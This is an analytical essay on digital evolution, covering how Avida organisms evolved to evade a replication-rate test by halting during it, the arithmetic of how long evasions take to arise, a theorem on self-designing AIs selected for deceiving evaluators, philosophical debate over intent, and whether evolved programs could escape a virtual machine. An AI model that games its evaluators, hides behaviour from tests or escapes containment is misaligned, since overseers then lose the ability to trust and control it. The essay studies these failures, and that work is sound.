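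Suppose that a system tests each organism and removes any whose measured replication rate is above 1. The population has three types:

| Type | Share of population | Real rate | Measured rate | Offspring under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visibly fast | 1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden fast | 1% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The average number of offspring is 1, so the last column also gives *w*. If offspring are exact copies, only the covariance matters. Let *z* be the gap between an organism's real and measured rates, which is 1 for the hidden fast type and 0 for the others. The average gap is 0.01, and the average of *w* times *z* is 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02. The covariance is therefore 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, and the average gap doubles to 0.02 in one generation.

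The same calculation for the measured rate gives a covariance of −0.01. The average measured rate falls from 1.01 to 1.00 and stays there. The average real rate stays at 1.02 through the first generation, because the loss of the visibly fast type offsets the spread of the hidden one, and then it rises. By the seventh generation, hidden fast organisms make up 57% of the population and the average real rate is 1.57, but anyone looking only at the measurements would conclude that the rule was working perfectly.

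The rule itself creates the advantage of getting round it. Without the rule, both fast types would leave two offspring each, and a fast organism would gain nothing by being measured as ordinary. Under the rule, an organism's fitness is its real replication rate multiplied by its chance of surviving the test. Any heritable change that lowers the measured rate but not the real rate will therefore raise the fitness of an organism that was at risk of removal. This holds whether the change stops replication during the test, makes the organism do a task only half the time, or triggers a fault in the measuring software.

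Inheritance matters as much as the advantage. If half of the hidden fast type's offspring lost the gap, the second term of the equation would be 0.01 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.01. This would cancel the covariance, so the gap would not spread.

Selection can also favour luck, which offspring don't inherit. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a mathematical model. Each individual inherits a genetic value, but its success depends on that value plus random noise, and only the most successful individuals reproduce. In simulated populations of 100,000, letting fewer individuals reproduce sped up genetic improvement up to a point, then slowed it, because the parents were increasingly the luckiest individuals and not the genetically best. The researchers call this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops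 being a good measure once it becomes a target. Because luck isn't heritable, no lineage in the model evolves a way round the test, but the results suggest that making a noisy test stricter can slow genetic improvement.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves a result closer to Ofria's case. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. A system's fitness is the sum of two parts that vary independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a copy that only ever produces further copies of itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches that of the fittest reachable program. The sum is highest only when both parts are at their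 highest, so the population approaches the maximum reachable deception as well as the maximum reachable capability.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, or whether evolution can reach any deceptive program. Without the assumption about copying, average fitness need not rise. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgement. This would remove the selection for deceiving people, but not for exploiting the criteria. Ofria's test was entirely automatic, and organisms still evolved ways round it.

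### How long the wait is

For a variant to spread, it first has to arise. The number of mutations per generation that get round a rule and go on to spread is roughly

*N* × *U* × *q* × 2*s*,

where *N* is the number of births per generation, *U* the number of mutations per birth, *q* the share of mutations that produce a working evasion, and *s* the advantage it gives. Dividing 1 by this number gives the average wait in generations.

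The factor 2*s* is there because most new variants disappear, even useful ones. A single organism can easily die before it reproduces, and a rare variant can die out by chance, as a family can. Once the variant is common, its advantage almost guarantees success. Haldane's formula, a rule of thumb, gives the chance that a lone beneficial mutant's descendants take over as 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. In the simplest model the variance is about 1, so the chance is about 2*s*. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove the formula for a wide class of models with large populations and moderately strong selection.

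For example, suppose *N* = 3,600 and *U* = 0.2, which are close to the values in Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiment, with *q* = 0.00001 and *s* = 0.1. The population then produces 720 mutations per generation, and one that gets round the rule appears about every 139 generations. Only one in five of these spreads, so the average wait for one that does is about 700 generations. In a freely mixing population, that variant would then grow from a single organism to half the population in fewer than 90 generations.

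The formula is accurate only when *s* is small. A more exact calculation for *s* = 0.1 gives a 17.6% chance of spreading instead of 20%, which lengthens the wait to about 790 generations. If the variance in offspring number were 2 instead of 1, the wait would double to about 1,400. An evasion that doubled an organism's replication rate would have about an 80% chance of spreading, so the wait would be only about 170 generations. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about *q*.

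| Share of mutations that work (*q*) | Average wait in generations | Chance of success within 15,873 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 700 | almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 7,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 70,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 million | 700,000 | 2% |

*The wait for N = 3,600, U = 0.2 and s = 0.1. The last column uses the length of Lenski and colleagues' runs.*

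A run of that length has an even chance of success when *q* is about 1 in 3 million. If *q* is 1 in 100 million, a single population of this size would wait about 700,000 generations, far longer than the run, but a population a thousand times larger would wait only about 700.

In the experiments by Lenski and colleagues, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of turning into one of the 25 others, so a particular substitution at a particular position occurred in about one birth in 10,000. With 3,600 births per generation, it would occur about once every three generations. If an evasion needed two particular substitutions in the same birth, the population would produce it about once in 28,000 generations. An evasion that needed three would take almost 280 million generations. A rule is therefore unlikely to last if a single substitution can defeat it, but it should hold indefinitely if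 defeating it takes three at once.

Nobody measured *q* for Ofria's test. A value of 1 in 100,000 would fit a trick that needs only one particular substitution but works in only about one organism in 50, because the rest of the genome must also be suitable. The Tierran parasite of size 51 that overcame its hosts' immunity shows that similar genomes can differ in this way.

### Useful steps and harmful ones

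A rule that takes several mutations to evade is less safe than this arithmetic suggests, because the mutations seldom have to happen together. The clearest evidence is the evolution of EQU, the hardest of Avida's nine logic functions. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions, and the ancestor would have needed at least 16 mutations to perform the function. Yet EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when they were not.

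The unsuccessful populations each tested about 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that had all the rewards, so a lack of trials doesn't explain their failure. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length. EQU evolved in none of the 50 unsuccessful populations, but the true chance could still be as high as about 6% per population, so the result doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve without rewards for simpler functions.

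In one successful population, the researchers traced every mutation on the line of descent. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only births in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first organism to perform EQU used 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Selection had preserved most of the instructions EQU needed because they were already useful for those simpler functions.

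Blocking one or two of the simpler functions made little difference. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 such combinations, and 124 of the 360 populations still evolved EQU. An experimenter who closes one route to an evasion may therefore achieve very little if there are others.

Blocking intermediate steps can work better if a trait depends on them. According to ISAL, the Avida researchers who killed organisms with certain intermediate traits found that those traits were important for evolving different behaviour in different environments. Ofria's organisms needed this kind of ability.

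Some routes to EQU went through harmful mutations. In the population the researchers traced, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful mutation immediately before it, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

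A simple estimate shows how much a harmful first mutation delays an evasion that needs two. If a variant's fitness is lower than normal by a fraction *δ*, its line contains on average 1/*δ* organisms before it dies out. That is two organisms at *δ* = 0.5, the number Lenski and colleagues found, and 33 at *δ* = 0.03, which gives a second mutation many more chances to occur. With the mutation settings above, an evasion that needs two particular substitutions would appear about every 830 generations if the first reduced fitness by 3%, compared with 28,000 if the first were fatal by itself.

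While a population waits for the second mutation, a different mutation that is immediately useful may spread through it instead. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models how often populations take the route through a harmful mutation, which depends on how many such routes there are, how harmful the first step is, and how large an advantage each alternative offers. An evasion that needs several mutations is therefore less likely to evolve when organisms have easier ways to improve, unless those improvements happen to supply its parts.

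### Evasions that copying destroys

An evasion also has to survive copying. In the populations that evolved EQU, the function needed a median of 28 instructions. At an error rate of 0.25% per instruction, about 93% of offspring inherit all 28 unchanged, so an evasion of similar size would need to raise an organism's replication rate by only about 7% to make up for the losses. At ten times that error rate, only 49% do, and the evasion would have to double the replication rate.

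Avida experiments confirm that a strain that replicates faster can still lose if mutations harm it more. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), the study of survival of the flattest, the slower but more robust strain won in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough. Wilke and Adami add that in two of the pairs, the losing strain replicated more than ten times as fast as the winner without mutations.

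A high mutation rate degrades complicated evasions of a rule but produces more new ones, and it favours those that depend on few instructions. It can also select directly for robustness to mutation, which *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* found tended to slow adaptation in the short term. Because a robust lineage can spread without replicating faster, limiting replication rates would not be enough to prevent a lineage from taking over.

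### Mutation rates that evolve

The estimate of the wait treats *U* as fixed. If organisms inherit their mutation rates and the rates can change, selection acts on them too. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first ran Avida at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The populations that adapted best had about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rates evolve, starting from well above or well below that value. In both cases the rates ended far below it, and the populations were much less fit than those kept at the best rate.

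Selection can favour mutation rates too low for long-term adaptation because most mutations with any effect do harm at once, while the rare useful ones help only later. Organisms that never mutated won all 50 contests against otherwise identical ones with the best long-term mutation rate, each in fewer than 40 generations, but they could not adapt further. In a simplified version of Avida, near-optimal rates evolved when populations could improve without first passing through harmful mutations. When Clune and colleagues added wide stretches of low fitness that populations had to cross to improve, the evolved rates again fell far below the optimum.

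This kind of short-sightedness can protect a rule. If *U* fell from 0.2 to 0.002 in the example, the average wait would rise from 700 generations to 70,000. Hintze's neural networks went further and evolved to switch off their own mutations. But the protection depends on stable conditions and on the experimenter letting mutation rates evolve.

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result in Avida populations switched between two environments, each of which rewarded some tasks and penalised others. In a constant environment, the mutation rate per instruction fell from 1 in 1,000 to a median of about 7 in a million. When the environment switched about every 30 generations, the rate stayed close to 1 in 1,000.

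Switching environments also changed which mutants a genome could produce. In experiments with a fixed mutation rate, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common genome from each population and made every possible version with one or two substitutions, more than three million per genome. After evolution in a constant environment, the median genome had one mutant perfectly suited to the other environment. After regular switching, the median was about 45,800, or roughly 1.5%. Random environmental changes produced no such increase, although they also kept mutation rates high.

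These organisms were adapting to different rewards, not getting round a test. Still, the result suggests that switching back and forth between two rules is risky, because a population that has repeatedly adapted to each may come to need only one or two mutations to get round whichever is in force. Both *U* and *q* would then be higher than in a population that had faced only one rule.

### When a rule is likely to fail, and when it should hold

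Programs are likely to evolve a way round a rule when the rule acts on a measurement rather than on the behaviour it is meant to control, the forbidden behaviour is still advantageous, and a small heritable change can make the measurement and the behaviour differ. Ofria's first test met all three conditions. More births give more chances for such a change, and rewards for partial steps let a population build up an evasion that would never arise in one go. Exempting exact copies from testing, as Ofria did, also makes evasion more likely.

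A rule is safest when a program can evade it only by giving up the benefit of breaking it, as with Ofria's last fix. As long as the software tracks the actual replication rate correctly, a larger population or a longer run doesn't make evasion more likely.

A rule that relies on a measurement can still hold if every evasion needs several changes that are useless or very harmful separately, or if copying errors destroy the evasion faster than its advantage spreads it. It also holds if nothing new can arise, as in Tierra once Ray made the organisms produce only identical offspring. But a rule that holds only because an evasion takes a long time to evolve is likely to fail if the experiment runs long enough. If an evasion takes 70,000 generations to evolve on average, the rule has about a 1.4% chance of failing within 1,000 generations, but it will almost certainly fail within a million.

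Experimenters rarely know *q*, which includes evasions they haven't thought of. They could estimate it by randomly mutating their current organisms and comparing how each mutant behaves in the test with how it behaves in the population. If none of three million mutants got round the rule, *q* would probably be below 1 in a million, and the average wait in the example would be at least 7,000 generations. They would have to repeat the check as the population evolved, because a mutation that does nothing in today's genomes may get round the rule in their descendants.

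## Whether selection can do the work of intent

The population arithmetic shows how a variant that gets round a rule can spread, and none of its terms stands for a plan or a goal. This suggests the following argument:

1. A constraint fails when a heritable variant arises that passes it as implemented, still produces the outcome the experimenter wanted to prevent, and spreads.
2. Such a variant can arise without anything that represents the constraint.
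3. It can spread without anything that represents the constraint.
4. Nothing can intend to defeat a constraint without representing it.

Therefore, a constraint can fail without anything intending to defeat it.

### Testing the premises

The claim about when a constraint fails mostly restates the definition of circumvention, and it describes only one way of failing. The GenProg candidate that deleted the target files disabled scoring for every program without its own lineage having to spread. A variant can also arise and score well without lasting, like Hintze's mutants that barely trained their networks.

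There is good evidence that variants can arise without anything representing the constraint. Random bit flips in Tierra occur at the same rate whatever their effect, so being useful didn't make the flip that produced the first parasite any more likely. People's knowledge did enter these systems through the instruction sets and, in Tierra and Avida, through the hand-written ancestor, but the designers weren't preparing ways round the constraints, and the Google experiment started from random bytes. The evidence is weaker when a language model writes the variants, because the model may represent the score and ways of exploiting it. The AlphaEvolve program that redefined "length" may have arisen this way, so it doesn't support the claim that nothing needs to represent the constraint.

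The claim about spreading needs a small correction. It should say that nothing has to represent the constraint as something to get past. Ofria's software contained the rule, so in a sense it did represent the constraint. But it only compared replication rates, and it let the halting organisms through for the same reason as ordinary ones. No part of the system represented getting past the test as a goal. The evaders spread because they left more copies. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, calls it an "almost tautological observation" that better replicators become more common.

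Intending to get round a rule requires, by definition, some representation of that rule. People too can get past a rule by accident. A visitor who walks through a gap in a hedge without noticing the locked gate did not intend to get round the gate.

The argument shows that constraints can fail in this way, but not that selection can defeat every constraint that a person could.

### Where selection matches an intending adversary

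Imagine a programmer who wants fast organisms to take over Ofria's population, knows about the test and can edit genomes.

Selection is at least as persistent as this programmer, provided that new variants keep arising and getting round the rule is still an advantage. When a mutant fails the test, the population loses one organism out of thousands, whereas the programmer might lose patience or get caught after a few attempts. But selection can also stop new variants from arising. In 12 of Hintze's populations, the organisms evolved to switch off their own mutations and then stopped changing, though the programmer would still have wanted to win.

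Selection can also get round a repair to the test. After Ofria randomised the test inputs, replication rates continued to rise because some organisms did their tasks only some of the time. A programmer trying to beat the new test would have had to study it and work out what it still missed. Selection doesn't require that step, because a repair changes which variants leave the most copies, and some suitable ones may already exist. Suppose an organism did its task only when the first number it read was larger than the second. If the first of the fixed test inputs happened to be smaller, the organism would never have done its task in the test and would always have passed. Such organisms could have been in the population before the repair, and afterwards they would still have passed about half the time.

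Selection matches the programmer only partly in how it responds to repairs, since Ofria's last fix held. The programmer could then have attacked the code that tracked the lineages. An Avida population could do so only if a mutation happened to affect that code, which organisms on a virtual machine can't normally reach.

Secrecy, however, protects a rule only from the programmer, who has to know something about it to plan a way round it. Programs can evolve a way round it by selection without any such knowledge. Bluffing has the same limitation, because a false announcement of a second test might deter the programmer but would not affect an evolving population.

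### Where selection falls short

Selection has no foresight, so it favours whatever leaves more copies now, even if the population later dies out. The programmer could have foreseen that Hintze's untrained mutants would leave sterile offspring. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution often puts existing structures to new uses, which can partly make up for the lack of foresight. According to a leading theory, for instance, feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped them fly. The Google programs similarly used the task input as a cue to validation. But such reuse depends on what is already available.

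Selection also does badly when a solution needs several steps that bring no benefit until all are in place, as with EQU when Avida offered no rewards for simpler functions. Cicala and colleagues found a similar limit in the Google experiment. Occasional pairings between niches normally let code that solved an easy polynomial reach a niche with a harder one. When the researchers isolated the niches, the programs solved nothing beyond first-degree polynomials such as 2*n*. Separate populations for each task, each 32 times the size of a niche, solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Rewarding near misses, by letting programs interact more often the closer their answers were, made no significant difference. Cicala and colleagues explain that the harder polynomials need distinct pieces of code, such as nested loops. A program with closer answers doesn't necessarily have more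 of those pieces.

These runs are the closest evidence on paths where every step lowers fitness, but their intermediate programs were mostly useless for the harder task rather than harmful. Crossing a long series of harmful steps should be harder still. A lineage can sometimes survive a single harmful step, as when one in Avida lost NAND just before it gained EQU.

Experimenters may not guess the best order in which to set tasks, but they can find a better one by studying what has already evolved. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population one task at a time, from easy to hard, it did worse on quadratic and cubic polynomials than when they followed a common line of descent from the evolved populations.

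A programmer could read a new rule and get past it at the first attempt, but a population can get past a rule it has never encountered only if an existing variant happens to pass. When Kumawat and colleagues repeatedly switched Avida populations between two environments, the populations came to produce many mutants suited to the environment they were not currently in, but only after repeated exposure to both.

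Finally, selection can't favour hiding from a test before the test has removed anything. In Ofria's experiment, replication rates stayed constant at first and rose only later, as expected if the test caught fast mutants until one arose that could pass. A programmer could have made the organisms hide from the start, and the test might then never have caught a fast one. An organism can still pass its first test by accident if a trait that evolved for another reason conceals what the test measures. In the Google experiment, skipping the copying could have been such a trait, evolved because it saved steps.

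### Dennett on reasons that nobody had in mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can understand evolution by taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it acted sensibly on beliefs and desires. From this stance, an organism in Ofria's test wants to survive, believes that it is being tested and hides its speed. This description works while the test inputs stay the same. But if the inputs changed, something that really had this belief and desire would look for another sign that it was being tested, which an organism that responded only to the old numbers could not do.

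Dennett also wrote of "free-floating rationales", which are reasons that evolution tracks before any mind represents them. In a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2015), he compares them to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to use the idea. Playing dead is an unusually clear example, because there was a good reason for the organisms to stop replicating during the test before even Ofria knew what it was.

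In a talk for Big Think, Dennett calls this sort of ability "competence without comprehension". He argues that comprehension is the result of many competences, not their source. The phrase suits Ofria's organisms better than talk of beliefs does, because it implies only that they could pass the test, not that they could have coped with a different one.

Dennett (1993) makes a stronger claim about selection itself in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He accepts that selection "can only filter" the variants that arise, but argues that it differs from an intelligent engineer only in degree. Some engineers are so bound by habit that they find the right design only if it happens to occur to them. He thinks no system, human or otherwise, responds to reasons perfectly. This is a fair warning against comparing selection with an ideal planner, since a real programmer would probably get past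 Ofria's test partly by trial and error.

Even so, the intentional stance seems to attribute too much to selection. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that the supposed beliefs of "Mother Nature" add nothing to the explanation. For example, the programmer might believe the false announcement of a second test and act on it, whereas selection depends only on what the test does, so the two seem to differ in more than degree.

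### Okasha on treating organisms and evolution as agents

According to Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), its author, the philosopher Samir Okasha, thinks that treating evolved organisms as agents is often justified, but that treating natural selection as an agent often leads to confusion. Reasons for treating an organism as an agent include flexible or goal-directed behaviour and traits that evolved because they gave an advantage. Okasha also requires "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they all contribute to its fitness.

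Ofria's halting organisms meet these conditions reasonably well. Their behaviour varied with their inputs, and both fast copying and halting during the test helped them to leave descendants. So we can say that they hid their speed to survive, in the sense that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. The description is less useful for a Tierran parasite whose processor has begun to copy a hyper-parasite, because it isn't clear which genome's goal the processor's behaviour now serves.

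Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, even in people, and so can't sharply separate agents from other things. That seems right, but it matters little here because the halting organisms are not a borderline case on this condition.

Treating evolution as the agent is riskier. Lehman and colleagues do this when they write that researchers outwitted evolution's "creative mischief". In Ofria's case, the organisms that did their tasks half the time may not have descended from the ones that halted, but such language suggests a single opponent that lost once and then found a better strategy. It also encourages people to expect that evolution will always find a solution. Wilson reports that Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness, and the mutation rates that evolved in Clune and colleagues' Avida experiments did not maximise it.

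### Millikan on functions that come from history

Ruth Millikan's account of purpose needs neither a designer nor an intentional stance. In the simplest case, set out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), something has the function of doing a job if it is a copy of earlier things that did that job, and it exists partly because they did it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. If a cosmic accident produced an exact double of a person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would lack the right history.

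On this account, the first mutant that stopped replicating on Ofria's test inputs did so without any purpose. In its descendants, the same code had a function, since it was there partly because it had saved their ancestors from removal. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the code was no longer useful but kept its function, like a can opener too damaged to open cans.

Millikan's account also helps to identify what the organisms were responding to. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) considers a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark objects. She argues that the frog's eye signals more than the presence of a black speck, because catching flies, or food, is what has helped frogs to survive, and specks as such never have. She accepts that the exact description of what helped them remains vague. By the same reasoning, Ofria's organisms halted in response to being tested,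 and the numbers were only how they detected the test. An organism that stopped when the same numbers turned up by chance in the population would be making a mistake.

Dennett would deny that there is a deep fact about this. He argues that when a vending machine's coin detector rejects a coin, the rejection counts as an error only in light of the users' purposes. Millikan's view is more useful for digital evolution because researchers can often, though not in Ofria's case, examine an organism's complete ancestry and see which effects kept its lineage going.

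Millikan does not think selection has intentions. She writes that nature doesn't represent its purposes and that nothing in the process resembles belief or inference. Her account also explains why evolved responses so often fail under a new rule, since they evolved to work under the conditions the programs' ancestors met and may not work under others.

### Traits that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected to the idea that natural selection can pick out one trait from another that always accompanies it. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If every animal with one trait has the other, both spread together, yet biologists say there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. In replies to critics of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) accept that only one of the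 traits may cause the animals' success. They object that the theory of natural selection can't explain what makes that trait the cause and the other a free rider, since selection has no mind to tell them apart.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that selection for a trait requires no mind. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) says a trait is selected for when it causes greater reproductive success. To find out whether the heart's pumping or its thumping is the cause, we could stop hearts from pumping while letting them thump, then muffle the noise while letting them pump. Sober (2008) gives the example of a toy that sorts marbles by shape. If all the round marbles in a batch are red, the toy selects the red ones too, but it selects them for being round.

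Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also deny that there are general laws about which traits are selected for. Sober replies that evolutionary models supply the generalisations needed. For example, in a simple model of sex ratios, there is selection for producing daughters if males outnumber females.

Ofria's case is a good test of this dispute. His halting organisms appeared dead in the test, and the software also measured them as no faster than their parents. The rule removed only organisms that measured as faster, so an organism that skipped its newest task during the test and otherwise replicated at its parent's rate would also have passed. Appearing dead may therefore have been a by-product of selection, like the thumping of the heart. The organisms that later did their tasks half the time could pass without appearing dead, so the two traits were separable.

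If the parent's recorded rate also came from the test, the mutant daughters of a halting parent had to appear dead to survive, so there was selection for appearing dead after all. Whether the rate came from the test depends on a detail of Ofria's code that he didn't publish. But missing evidence about the past doesn't mean there is no fact about what happened, as Millikan also stresses.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that artificial selection is easier because we can ask the breeder which trait was selected for. Ofria's experiment suggests that the breeder's answer can be wrong. Asked at the start, he would presumably have said that his system kept organisms that replicated no faster than their parents, when in fact it kept organisms that measured as no faster. His answer would have told us his aim, but we would still have needed the causal facts to know what the system selected for.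 If so, a breeder's intentions don't solve the problem that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raise, and Sober's causal account treats natural and artificial selection in the same way.

### What "cheating" and "playing dead" mean

Lehman and colleagues call Krcah's toppling pole a "cheat". People who cheat usually know a rule and break it for gain, but the pole did not know the rule and scored well under the rule as written. Lehman and colleagues also compare such results to a lawyer finding a loophole or a genie granting a wish too literally. Both comparisons are slightly misleading, because the lawyer and the genie presumably understand what the other person wanted.

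In digital evolution, "cheating" describes a mismatch between a score and the experimenter's aim, not the program's state of mind. Biologists likewise don't imply intent when they use the word for organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without contributing, as Ray's cheaters did.

"Playing dead" could mean only that an organism stopped replicating during the test, that it stopped because doing so had saved its ancestors, or that it was trying to make an observer believe it was dead. Ofria's account gives good reason to accept the second meaning and no reason to accept the third. Lehman and colleagues compare the test to a predator, and the comparison fits because an animal that goes limp when a predator seizes it can survive without any idea of what the predator believes.

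The halting was deceptive if a trait counts as deceptive whenever it spreads by producing misleading measurements, but not if deception requires an aim to mislead.

### Whether there is an opponent

One objection to comparing selection with an adversary is that an experimenter like Ofria has no opponent until he writes a rule, because the rule itself creates the pressure to get past it.

This is largely correct, although competition and the task rewards, not the test, made being fast an advantage. Selection also does not always depend on an outside rule. In Sober's example of the sex ratio, the population's own mix of males and females creates the selection pressure.

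The objection is right that "defeat" is a metaphor when no one intends to defeat the constraint. But the constraint still failed, because replication rates rose anyway. The objection also suggests a remedy, which is to remove the benefit of evasion. Ofria's last fix did this, though a human programmer might have kept looking for a way round it out of stubbornness.

Outside pressure doesn't necessarily rule out goals, either. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that external "fields" direct things towards goals, and distinguish this from self-direction. If we can treat the test and the rewards as such a field, the population's movement towards faster replication might count as goal-directed. But it would not follow that any organism, or the population, had an intention.

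### Whether the organisms already have a goal

The opposite objection is that these cases may involve goals. Artificial intelligence textbooks often define an agent as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which can include a thermostat. An organism that stops when it receives certain numbers meets that definition, and on Millikan's account its stopping also has a purpose. Perhaps the organism has a very simple goal of avoiding removal, in which case selection did not produce the behaviour without a goal.

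If a goal can be as simple as that, the objection is right about the organisms in which the response had already evolved. But intent also requires some state of the organism to represent an outcome and guide behaviour towards it. A comparison with a stored number could at most represent that a test is currently under way. Nothing in Ofria's account suggests that an organism also represented survival and chose halting as a way to achieve it.

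One way to look for a richer goal is to see what happens when the usual method fails. Millikan associates real rationality with a wide range of helpful, context-dependent responses, including different responses to the same immediate situation. A programmer who wanted to get past the test could try another method when the first stopped working, but an organism that only halted on particular numbers had no other method, so the population needed new variants to arise or spread.

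Philosophers disagree about how much agency simple systems have. Babcock and McShea treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how many layers of control an agent contains, so Ofria's organisms would have very little. *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* is more sceptical about attributing agency to all organisms, and rejects the claim that adaptation by natural selection can't explain their agency. For the halting organisms, selection already explains why the response spread, and calling them agents adds little to that explanation.

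The main argument holds even under a generous definition of a goal. The first organism to halt during the test did so because of a random mutation, before halting had ever succeeded. If its descendants had a simple goal, they had it because the constraint had already begun to fail. The organisms that did their tasks half the time are an even clearer case, since they needed no cue that a test was under way. A program that always returns an empty list doesn't detect anything about its tests either.

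Selection can, however, produce organisms that represent outcomes, such as humans. Such an organism could plan for a rule it had never encountered, or hide before its first test. None of the programs in these experiments is known to have done either.

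## Whether evolution could defeat containment outside the experiment

Ofria's organisms got round a test inside Avida, and Ray's went on evolving inside Tierra after he set the mutation rate to zero. Escape is harder, because an evolved program would have to get past the barrier around its virtual machine and then keep copying itself on a real computer. Computer viruses already copy themselves on real computers, and some AI systems now can too, but it is less clear that either evolves.

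### Ray's case for a virtual machine

Ray gave three reasons for running Tierra on a simulated computer, the most urgent being the danger of evolving viruses. He could also move a virtual machine to new hardware, whereas organisms written for one processor would become obsolete along with it. His third reason was that real machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost every mutation is fatal. If so, organisms written in it would probably not evolve at all, and the other two reasons would not matter. He thought that existing viruses, worms and Core War programs could replicate but, "fortunately", not evolve.

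Tierra's own language is much less brittle. Its 32 instructions have no numbers attached. Each takes up five bits, and five bits have exactly 32 patterns, so a flipped bit always turns one valid instruction into another, though the new instruction may still ruin the program. By contrast, Redcode, the language of Core War, has ten basic operations in some versions, but most of these come with one or two numbers, and Ray calculated that this makes about 100 billion different instructions.

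Later experiments suggest that brittleness is less of a safeguard than Ray thought. Engineers didn't design Z80 machine code to evolve, yet self-copying programs arose in it from random bytes and, in Cicala and colleagues' experiment, later evolved to do arithmetic. But copying was easy in that experiment's simulated world, because a program only had to copy 32 bytes into the space next to it. A program on an ordinary computer has to find somewhere to put its copy and get the operating system to run it.

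### From a locked computer to a simulated one

The virtual machine was not Ray's own idea. According to Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, Ray first planned to let organisms evolve in the memory of a real personal computer, which he would isolate, label "containment facility" and fit with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Levy points out that someone could still have transferred the organisms to another computer through negligence or sabotage. In November 1988 a student's worm had spread across the internet, although it did not evolve. Levy thought natural selection would favour whichever of Ray's organisms were hardest to eradicate.

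About a year after the worm, Ray took his plan to Los Alamos, where the artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he simulate a computer instead. The organisms would be written in a language that no real processor used, so they would not work outside the simulated computer, even if someone released them on purpose. Langton and Farmer also warned him that mutations would probably break his programs. Ray expected to need years to get any evolution, but parasites evolved on the first run, in January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom.

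Under the original plan, safety would have depended on everyone who came near the computer, but with a virtual machine it depends mainly on whether the software is correct.

### Tierra on a network

Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, wrote that his organisms "can not escape" and described the virtual computer as "effectively a containment facility". He then announced a plan to run the system in the background on thousands of computers on the internet, using processor time donated by their owners. Organisms would evolve freely across the whole network, which Ray called a biodiversity reserve. He hoped that a more complex environment would favour organisms that ran several different processes at once, and would set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to 600 million years ago. In earlier runs, organisms that began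 with two processors had evolved to use 16, the most that Tierra allowed.

The experiment went ahead. The publications list on Tom Ray's website includes a technical report on a network experiment that ran from April 1996 to November 1997.

An organism that spread from one country to another in this reserve would still have been contained, because it remained data for a copy of Tierra, on a computer whose owner had chosen to take part. But a bigger reserve produces more births, and so more chances for rare mutations, including any that exploit a fault in Tierra's software. It also puts that software on computers the experimenter doesn't control.

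### What an escape would take

A virtual machine contains its organisms only if its software has no fault that they can exploit. Evolved programs have exploited faults in other simulators, as Feldt's aircraft controllers did when they overflowed the force calculation. If Tierra failed to check one kind of write, an organism could alter memory outside its world. Most such writes would do nothing, or would crash the simulation and end every lineage in it. A few might help the organism, perhaps by raising the number that set its share of processor time, and selection would favour those.

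An organism that did this would have got round a limit on resources, but it would still be a Tierran program that only Tierra could run. To escape, it would have to write a self-copying program in the real processor's language and get the processor to run it. Selection would not favour a partly finished attempt, because an incomplete program would leave no copies. If the second program needed 20 particular bytes, a random 20-byte string would match about once in 10^48 tries. A billion computers each testing a billion strings a second would need more than 10^22 years to find a match. Other strings would presumably work too, but the search would still be impractical unless there were an enormous number of them.

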